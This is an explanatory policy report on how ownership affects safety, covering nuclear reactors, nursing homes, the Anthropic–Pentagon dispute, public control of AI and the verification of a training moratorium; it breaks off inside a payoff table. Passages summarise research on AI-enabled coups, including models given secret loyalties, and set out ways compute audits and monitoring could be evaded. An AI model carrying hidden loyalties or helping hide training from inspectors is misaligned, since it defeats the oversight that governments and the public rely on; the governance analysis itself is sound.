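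### Nuclear reactors with more to gain from running

Most American nuclear reactors once belonged to utilities that charged regulated prices based on their costs. When states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of the reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

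Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that kept regulated prices, to remove the effect of industry-wide improvements. The measures were fires, unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them improved at the reactors that changed hands, although the size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the same reactors' electricity output also rose, by about 10 percentage points.

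Hausman thinks both changes have the same cause. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses a great deal when it stops. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million in sales each day it is idle. An owner who maintains the reactor well avoids both accidents and idle days. Under the old rules, a utility could recover its costs from customers, so it had less to gain from running the plant well.

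*Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) describes the sellers as regulated utilities that investors already owned. The study therefore tests what happens when private owners have more to gain from profit, and doesn't compare public owners with private ones.

The improvement itself is also in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of research on emergency shutdowns, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responds to their criticisms. Neither side found that the sales made reactors less safe, so the most cautious conclusion is that a stronger profit motive did no measurable harm.

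Nobody can measure the most important risk, a catastrophic accident, because such accidents are too rare. Hausman assumes that this risk rises and falls with smaller failures, and stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut a plant down. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running, especially since the law limits what owners must pay after a disaster. An owner about to close a plant permanently might also skip repairs, because it would have little future income to protect.

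### Nursing homes after a private equity purchase

A stronger profit motive appears to have increased deaths in American nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, try to raise their value quickly and usually sell them within three to seven years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, including 1,674 bought by such firms. It covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

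After private equity firms bought nursing homes, the death rate in those homes rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, relative to other homes. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, which would hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the distance from each patient's home to nursing homes, since people tend to choose one nearby and some go to a private equity home mainly because it is the closest. They found that private equity ownership raised the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11%, which they calculate amounts to about 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years.

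The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who provide most of the everyday care, by 3%. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. In the distance-based comparison, the amount billed per stay rose by 8%, so the worse care did not come with a lower price.

Homes could do this without losing much business because the quality of care is hard to judge. Families respond little to published ratings, and government programmes provide about three-quarters of the average home's income, at daily rates that do not depend on quality. Hart and colleagues' theory predicts that private owners will make harmful cost cuts in this kind of service. Competition for patients may still help. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased nursing staff where there were many competing homes but reduced it where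 there were few.

The gap between 2% and 11% shows how much the result depends on the method. The larger figure is right only if patients who live close to private equity homes would otherwise have been as likely to die as similar patients who live farther away. The two groups look very similar in age and health. Private equity firms tend to choose particular kinds of home, often large, urban and poorly rated, so the effect might differ at other kinds of home. The study is good evidence that intense, short-term profit pressure can be more dangerous than ordinary profit pressure. But it leaves out public and nonprofit homes, so it does not show that a public owner would have saved those patients.

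### State programmes under pressure to deliver

Public organisations can also neglect safety when their superiors care most about output. The American government made nuclear warheads at plants it owned in 13 states. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a report for Congress, found evidence of contamination at most, if not all, of the sites. It gave several reasons, including the urgency of weapons production and decades of self-regulation without independent oversight. The energy secretary, James Watkins, blamed "a 40-year culture cloaked in secrecy".

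Private contractors ran many of the plants, but not always for profit. DuPont built and first operated the Hanford plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of $1. In 1990, *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated that fixing the sites' problems could cost up to $155 billion. By 2024 the Department of Energy put its environmental liabilities at $544 billion, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

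Private factories caused similar pollution in the same decades. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that federal pollution rules had until recently focused mainly on private industry. The weapons sites therefore show what happened when a public owner escaped outside regulation, but they do not show that public owners are inherently worse than private ones.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences reportedly said that it could have happened only in a capitalist country, where profit mattered more than safety. Seven years later, a reactor exploded at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl plant. Experts had recommended a safer type of reactor for the site. The state chose the RBMK instead, partly because local suppliers could provide much of what it needed, whereas only one Soviet factory could make the large pressure vessels for the safer type.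 This account comes from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers.

Inserting an RBMK reactor's control rods to shut it down could at first speed up the nuclear reaction. Engineers had noticed this flaw at another plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it before the Chernobyl accident. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, blames poor communication between designers, operators and regulators, unclear responsibility, and a failure to learn from Three Mile Island. The state owned, designed and regulated the reactors, which made criticism risky. The head of a later Soviet inquiry told *Nuclear Engineering International* of a warning that the inquiry's work could have serious political consequences.

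In January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching because rubber seals might fail in the cold. Managers at NASA, the government's space agency, objected to this advice, and Morton Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. A presidential commission found that NASA had been trying to fly more often than it could manage. It had made nine flights in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. Its safety staff also worked under the managers they were supposed to check.

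The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Profit also played a part, since the commission concluded that Morton Thiokol's managers had changed their advice "to accommodate a major customer".

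These cases disprove the idea that an organisation becomes careful once it no longer has to earn a profit. They cannot show how often public programmes fail, because successful launches and decades without an accident at a power station do not lead to inquiries. In other cases, the public owner has the better record. A private company owned the Fukushima reactors that melted down in 2011, while France's mainly state-owned electricity company has run dozens of reactors for decades without an accident on that scale.

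### Ownership, competition and outside inspectors

Owners seem to take more care when a failure quickly harms their own interests, or when an outsider can see the danger and stop the work. Reactor owners faced both pressures. Nursing homes could reduce care without losing much income. The weapons plants had no customers who could leave and, for decades, no independent inspector.

Some direct evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors that went through longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events, after adjusting for many other differences. The reviews may have found faults, or slower projects may have been more careful for other reasons. But strong internal discipline can sometimes be enough without independent inspection. The US Navy's reactor programme largely regulates itself and reports that it has never had a reactor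 accident.

The effect of competition depends on what people are competing for. It can improve a nursing home if families can move their relatives elsewhere. The weapons plants and the shuttle had no commercial rivals, but their managers were under pressure to meet production targets or launch dates. The weapons plants were also part of an arms race. A public AI laboratory with orders to beat China could face the same pressure.

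Some AI failures immediately cost the developer money, just as a reactor shutdown costs the plant's owner. A regulator could strengthen the incentive to prevent such failures by taking unsafe models offline. A week without selling its models would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales, far more than California's maximum fine for a violation. But a company that looks less hard for misalignment might lose nothing for a long time, because neither customers nor inspectors can yet reliably detect misalignment.

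Applying this evidence to public ownership of AI takes some guesswork, since no public developer works at the frontier. A national laboratory would probably find money for safety more easily than a small town's water utility does, but the government might be as reluctant to punish or close it as it would be with the Navy. The evidence therefore doesn't justify exempting a publicly owned laboratory from outside inspectors with the power to stop its work. It is much less useful for judging the strongest safety argument for public ownership, that a single owner could end the race between developers, because none of the three statistical studies examined a public takeover of competing companies.

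## Who would control AI under public ownership

If a single public body took over the American AI developers and ended the race between them, its leaders would control the country's most powerful AI. The case for public ownership therefore depends partly on who would appoint those leaders and who could stop them.

### Two fears about power

Supporters of public ownership fear that a few unelected executives will gain enormous power. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold most of its general votes, and the public cannot remove them. If AI comes to do much of a country's research, office work and military planning, the people who decide how it behaves will make choices that elected governments make today. An executive could train a model to favour the company's interests, and outsiders might never find out.

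Opponents of public ownership are more afraid of the government than of companies. Unlike a company, whose customers can leave, a government has an army, a police force and the power to tax. But it needs many people to cooperate in using these powers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials who are ordered to falsify an election count can refuse or tell a newspaper. Replacing these people with AI would remove much of this restraint.

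Some people fear abuse by both governments and AI companies. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and counted AI companies among the possible abusers. Each side found new evidence in two disputes between Anthropic and the American government that year.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could attack people without a human deciding to. Under those terms, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement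 worth up to $200 million. The limits existed only in the terms, because once the Pentagon had a model on its own systems, Anthropic could not see what officials asked it, alter it or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, some of which might be lawful only because Congress had not yet considered them.

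On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Lin points out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military work. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides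 were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. Before the ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. On August 27, Lin ruled for the company on almost all its claims, finding that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising them and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott.

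The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a 2018 law on government purchasing. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly insists on the limits in its contract is not the kind of danger the law was written to address.

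The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon stressed how unpredictable AI is, and one called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Every frontier developer's models are unpredictable in this way.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree because it has overturned panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin's ruling against the parallel designation and the boycott was still in effect when the appeals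 court ruled.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5

The government used export controls in its next dispute with Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had to switch the models off for every customer to be sure of complying (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

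The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and said the method had found only a few minor, already known security flaws, which other publicly available models could find without a workaround. Officials may have had classified evidence they could not share, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was reasonable.

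The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted the government. It describes the main problem as the lack of a settled procedure for deciding who may delay or restrict a model. Amazon also trains its own models, so an informal system could let one developer influence whether a competitor's product stays on sale.

### What the two episodes show about ownership

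Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a narrower case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

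Supporters of public ownership can agree with Hegseth that a company should not decide how a democracy fights. Opponents can reply that a manager appointed by the president would probably have accepted "all lawful uses" without a public argument. Anthropic's refusal at least made people discuss what the law should allow.

The executives had less power than their critics suggest, and private ownership did not keep the government out. The government barred their company from federal work in one afternoon and took its best models off the market on another. Competitors also weakened the executives' refusal. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

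### Control without ownership

A government can increase its control over private AI developers in many steps before it buys or seizes a company. People often call this gradual process "soft nationalisation".

| Step | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information about new models and large data centres | President Biden's 2023 order requiring safety-test results |
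| Early access | Time to examine a model before its release | The voluntary 30-day procedure from June 2026 |
| Security rules | A say over who may use or work on a model | The Fable 5 order |
| Priority contracts | First claim on a product in an emergency | Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act |
| Appointed managers | Day-to-day control, while private investors keep shares | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
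| Nationalisation | Full ownership and control | None so far in frontier AI |

The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move through three stages. Officials would first learn what developers are doing, then require their permission for some training or releases, and finally bring the companies into secret military and intelligence work. Developers would end up much like weapons makers, which are privately owned but depend on the state.

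Full nationalisation would come only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The most likely causes are a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discovered too late, heavy military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. Without such a cause, officials who can get what they want through contracts and security rules have little reason to take over the companies. A takeover would cause disputes over compensation and disrupt the companies' many contracts for computing and energy. It could also weaken the competition and drive away the talent that put American companies ahead.

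A serious drawback of soft nationalisation is that voters may not notice it. The June procedure is voluntary, but several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access to their models. A company that sells to federal agencies, or fears another order like the one in June, may not feel free to refuse. Congress would at least have to debate a law like Senator Bernie Sanders's bill in public, and could attach conditions to the new powers.

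### Why China steers its developers

China's government could take over a private AI company more easily than the American government could, but The Cairo Review argues that this is one reason China does not need to. Officials can already influence a developer through the Communist Party, data and security rules, and state-owned customers. They can also build large computing centres and choose who uses them. A company that wants computing power, customers and permission to release its models has strong reasons to follow official priorities.

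A takeover could also damage what makes the companies useful. China's leading developers depend on young researchers, contact with scientists abroad and the freedom to change products quickly. A nationalised laboratory could fall behind, even with plenty of state computing power, if its best staff left or its managers had to wait for official approval at every step. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirms that private companies are an important part of the Chinese system.

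Beijing might go further if a company became indispensable and resisted instructions, if a model caused a major security or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It might also act if an American developer gained a dangerous lead or Chinese companies moved their computing to places Beijing could not control. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licences and direct orders.

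China's experience shows that a state can direct AI developers without owning them, so public ownership is not the only way to control executives. It also weakens the common argument that private ownership protects citizens from the state. Private ownership does so only if companies can refuse official demands and independent courts will hear their complaints.

### One project or several

The most detailed warning about AI and seizures of power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. It starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone, because plotters need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse or expose the plot. Advanced AI could replace these people in three ways.

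- A leader could order staff to build military or administrative systems that obey the leader personally, instead of the law.
- A few insiders could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models that it helped to build.
- A small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade with the skill of thousands of experts.

Company executives, presidents and generals could all try to use AI to seize power. But Hadshar and Davidson argued in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that merging the Western developers would increase this danger. Nobody outside the merged project would have comparable AI to detect or resist a plot. The project would also combine the state's existing powers with the strongest AI. They tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake.

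Supporters of a single project reply that it would be easier to protect and watch. Inspectors could concentrate on a few sites, and legislators would have one set of managers to question. Security was weak when Belfield proposed an allied project in 2024. No AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a dishonest employee. Anyone who stole the best model could also use it to gain power. Hadshar and Davidson were less sure that a merger would improve security, because a single project would attract more determined spies.

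Guards and locked buildings protect a project from outsiders, but they do little against a president or director who has authority over it. The case for having a single project is therefore stronger as a way to prevent theft than as a way to prevent abuse of power.

Having several developers doesn't solve the problem by itself. If each of five companies independently had a 30% chance of obeying an improper order, the chance that at least one would obey is about 83%. A single independent project with the same 30% chance would be harder to corrupt, but its chance of obeying would be much higher than 30% if the president had chosen its director for loyalty. With five developers, if only one obeyed, the other four could warn the public and help people defend themselves, provided that the one that obeyed was not far ahead of them.

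### Safeguards against a president who appoints the overseers

Supporters of public ownership usually propose independent supervision. That supervision would face its hardest test under a president who wanted to use AI against political opponents and filled every available post with loyalists.

An *independent commission*, like the one in Bernie Sanders's bill, would slow this president, but much less if congressional leaders friendly to the president wrote the lists of candidates. The bill's limits on dismissing commissioners might not hold. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions with similar protection, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out of office while their lawsuits continued.

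The commission would also control only the public's shares. It would have no authority over purchasing rules or export controls, which officials used against Anthropic, so it could not have stopped either order.

*Split voting rights* would protect a company's existing policies better than they would protect it from threats. If public and private directors each held half of the board seats, neither side alone could remove an existing ban on mass surveillance. But a president could still put pressure on the private side. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Many shareholders would give way over smaller losses. A deadlocked board could also fail to adopt new limits as AI gained new abilities. Removing the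 government's votes entirely would prevent it from misusing them but leave the executives in charge.

*Legislative oversight* depends on what Congress knows and whether it wants to act. Members cannot easily discuss secret programmes in public. Some of them knew for years that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but most Americans learned of it only from a leak in 2013. Congress also finds it hard to take back a power it has granted, because the president can veto the bill and 34 of the 100 senators can uphold the veto. Congress can refuse to fund an agency, but that threat would have little effect on a public developer that earned tens of billions of dollars from customers. A founding law should therefore limit how the developer's AI can be used and send its income to the Treasury, so that the developer needs new funding from Congress every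 year.

Courts were the strongest check in the Pentagon dispute, but an imperfect one. Lin's final ruling came six months after the president's order, and in April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict. Full public ownership would weaken this check. Anthropic could sue because it was a private company with constitutional rights. The director of a public laboratory who refused the same demand would be a government employee, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what such employees say as part of their official duties. A nationalisation law would have to give staff a legal right to refuse unlawful orders and report them to someone outside the executive branch.

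*Several public developers* would help only if different people appointed their managers. The United States has had two main nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952. They check each other's technical work, but both answer to the president. A laboratory under a state government or a public university would be harder for a president to control. But more developers could mean more racing, as Gan's model suggests, and few states could afford to compete at the frontier.

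Other governments would appoint some of the overseers of Belfield's allied project, so no American president could dismiss those overseers. But a president could send troops to seize any data centre on American soil. The allies could resist this only if they kept some of the computers and a working copy of the best model in their own countries.

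## Whether a moratorium could be enforced and what delay would cost

A halt would postpone the question of who should control superintelligent AI. But each government would need a way to verify that the others had stopped, and everyone would wait longer for the medical and other advances that such AI might bring.

### Four earlier halts

Scientists and governments have stopped promising work before, with mixed results.

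| Halt | Profit forgone | Who could break it | How breaches came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments combining DNA, 1974–75 | Almost none, as no company yet sold the results | A few well-equipped laboratories | No known breach during the halt |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Almost none | Foreign and privately funded laboratories, quite legally | Reports from researchers who received grants |
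| Ozone-destroying chemicals, from 1987 | Modest, as companies could sell substitutes | Any chemical factory | Customs checks and measurements of the air |
| Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | Small so far | A skilled biologist with access to a fertility clinic | A journalist, and the scientist's own announcement |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The halt ended after seven months, when a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules for most of the work. Researchers could tolerate a wait of that length, and they depended on grants and on one another's good opinion. They had more reason to break the rules once there was money to be made. In 1977, when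 several teams were competing to produce insulin in bacteria, a team in San Francisco used carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results, and *Science* magazine revealed the breach months later.

*Gain-of-function research* makes a virus more infectious or more harmful in order to study it. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue. The pause ended in December 2017, once the government had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals. Officials and scientists often disagreed about which experiments it covered. The NIH let an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, continue funding coronavirus experiments in Wuhan on the condition that it report any modified virus that grew much better than the original. In 2021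 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a worrying result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the four. Its members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest maker of the main ones, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and could sell the replacements. Members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China cracked down.

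Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and leading scientists agreed in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to attempt one yet. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Some of his colleagues had known and kept quiet. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and by 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth. That year, however, an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether it could make the procedure safe, so these bans may soon face more commercial pressure.

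Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has studied other "technological temptations" that people resisted. The group's case studies, by Jeffrey Heninger, cover nuclear power, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and infecting volunteers to test vaccines faster. In each case society gave up benefits that may have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Social disapproval was a strong deterrent, especially when enforceable rules backed it. But no single company could have collected most of those benefits, so any one company may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

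Frontier developers have much more to lose. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a halt to training, but investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion because they expect better ones. The earlier halts show that people can hold back from a technology for years, but none stopped an industry this large from developing its main product.

### How inspectors would look for training runs

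Governments could verify a halt because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips for months. The table gives rough figures for a 100-day run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It assumes each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer.

| Calculations in the run | H100 chips needed | Electricity needed |
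|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 40 megawatts, like 34,000 American homes |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 4 megawatts, like 3,400 homes |
| 10<sup>24</sup>, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement | 290 | 0.4 megawatts, like 340 homes |

Enforcement could most easily start with the chip supply, because so few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them. Governments could register every chip as it left the factory and require its owner to report any sale. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to register. Their owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records.

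*Data-centre inspections* would show whether the declared chips were there. Satellites and electricity companies can spot a 40-megawatt site, but a 0.4-megawatt one could fit into an ordinary office building. Companies could still use the chips to serve customers, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots.

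Cloud providers rent out computing power, so they know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A law could make them verify customers' identities and report anything that looked like a large training run. Someone could split a run between several providers, so a central office would have to combine the reports. Governments already have another reason to watch this market, because Chinese organisations can rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. The American government restricted that access in November 2026 (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

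Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how auditors could check a slowdown inside AI companies. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, purpose, user and model, and an independent auditor would verify a public summary. They think the basic version would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promises outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk assessors.

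An audit that could miss 6% of a company's computing power might be acceptable in a slowdown, but the error would be serious in a halt. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about 48 days.

### Better methods, open models and scattered chips

Every method of checking compliance with a halt would become less reliable as developers learned to do more with fewer calculations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). Outsiders had generally assumed the figures were higher.

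A law that covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs would therefore miss some of the most capable ones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made this point the same day, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

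MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would still have ruled out a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 100 times the limit. But if methods improved as fast as MIRI's researchers assume, the number of H100 chips needed to match that model in a 100-day run would fall from 29,000 to 290 in a little over four years. The draft agreement restricts research to prevent such improvements, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

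The disclosure worried some people who want international limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because small unmonitored clusters may already be dangerous or soon will be. One reader replied that the statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Another concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

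Limits on the first stage of training would also miss abilities that a model gains later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomes shared measures but warns that loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. If governments capped only the first stage, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Anthropic would rather combine tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of its skill at escaping monitoring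 and its share of AI research work.

Open-weight models create another gap because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who starts from such a model pays only for the additional training. A halt would stop stronger open models from appearing, but people could still improve the old ones.

Developers can also *spread training over several sites*. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers on computers on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, a sixteenth of MIRI's limit. Slow connections between sites still make this method hard to use for the largest models, but a government that wanted to hide a project could link many small sites by private cable.

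Governments could probably detect the largest training runs for a few years. They would have much less chance of enforcing the decades-long halt that MIRI thinks may be necessary, unless they could also slow research into better methods. A shorter slowdown is easier to check but achieves less. In their online summary of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration by about a year. They say a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate something more durable.

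### Whether China would stop too

Opponents of a moratorium often say that China would continue developing advanced AI. This is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone, since Chinese developers might catch up within about a year. It is weaker against a joint halt, which would bind China as well. A joint halt would depend on whether China would agree to it and whether each country could trust the other.

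The US and Chinese governments talked about AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's list of results, including two on AI: a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

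The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC they had also agreed to always keep a human involved in major military actions. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In public, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

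So far, the written results commit the two countries to talking and to warning each other. They do not limit training or give anyone inspection rights. They are still useful, because a country that suspected a breach could ask about it before retaliating.

American chip controls make an agreement both easier and harder. Bessent said that China's own chips were probably many years behind, though he has political reasons to present the controls as a success. If he is right, China would struggle to overtake the United States quickly by breaking a halt. But China could see a halt as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The more chips China makes for itself, the less other countries can learn about its supply from foreign factories' records.

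Some people think no agreement could hold because the AI race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by building AI whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Katja Grace disputed this in a 2023 *TIME* article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She compared the developers to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice under everyone, including themselves.

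Suppose two countries are racing to build advanced AI. Winning is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to each. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

| What the two countries do | Value to the first country if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | Value if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The first builds and the second pauses | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
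| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| The first pauses and the second builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

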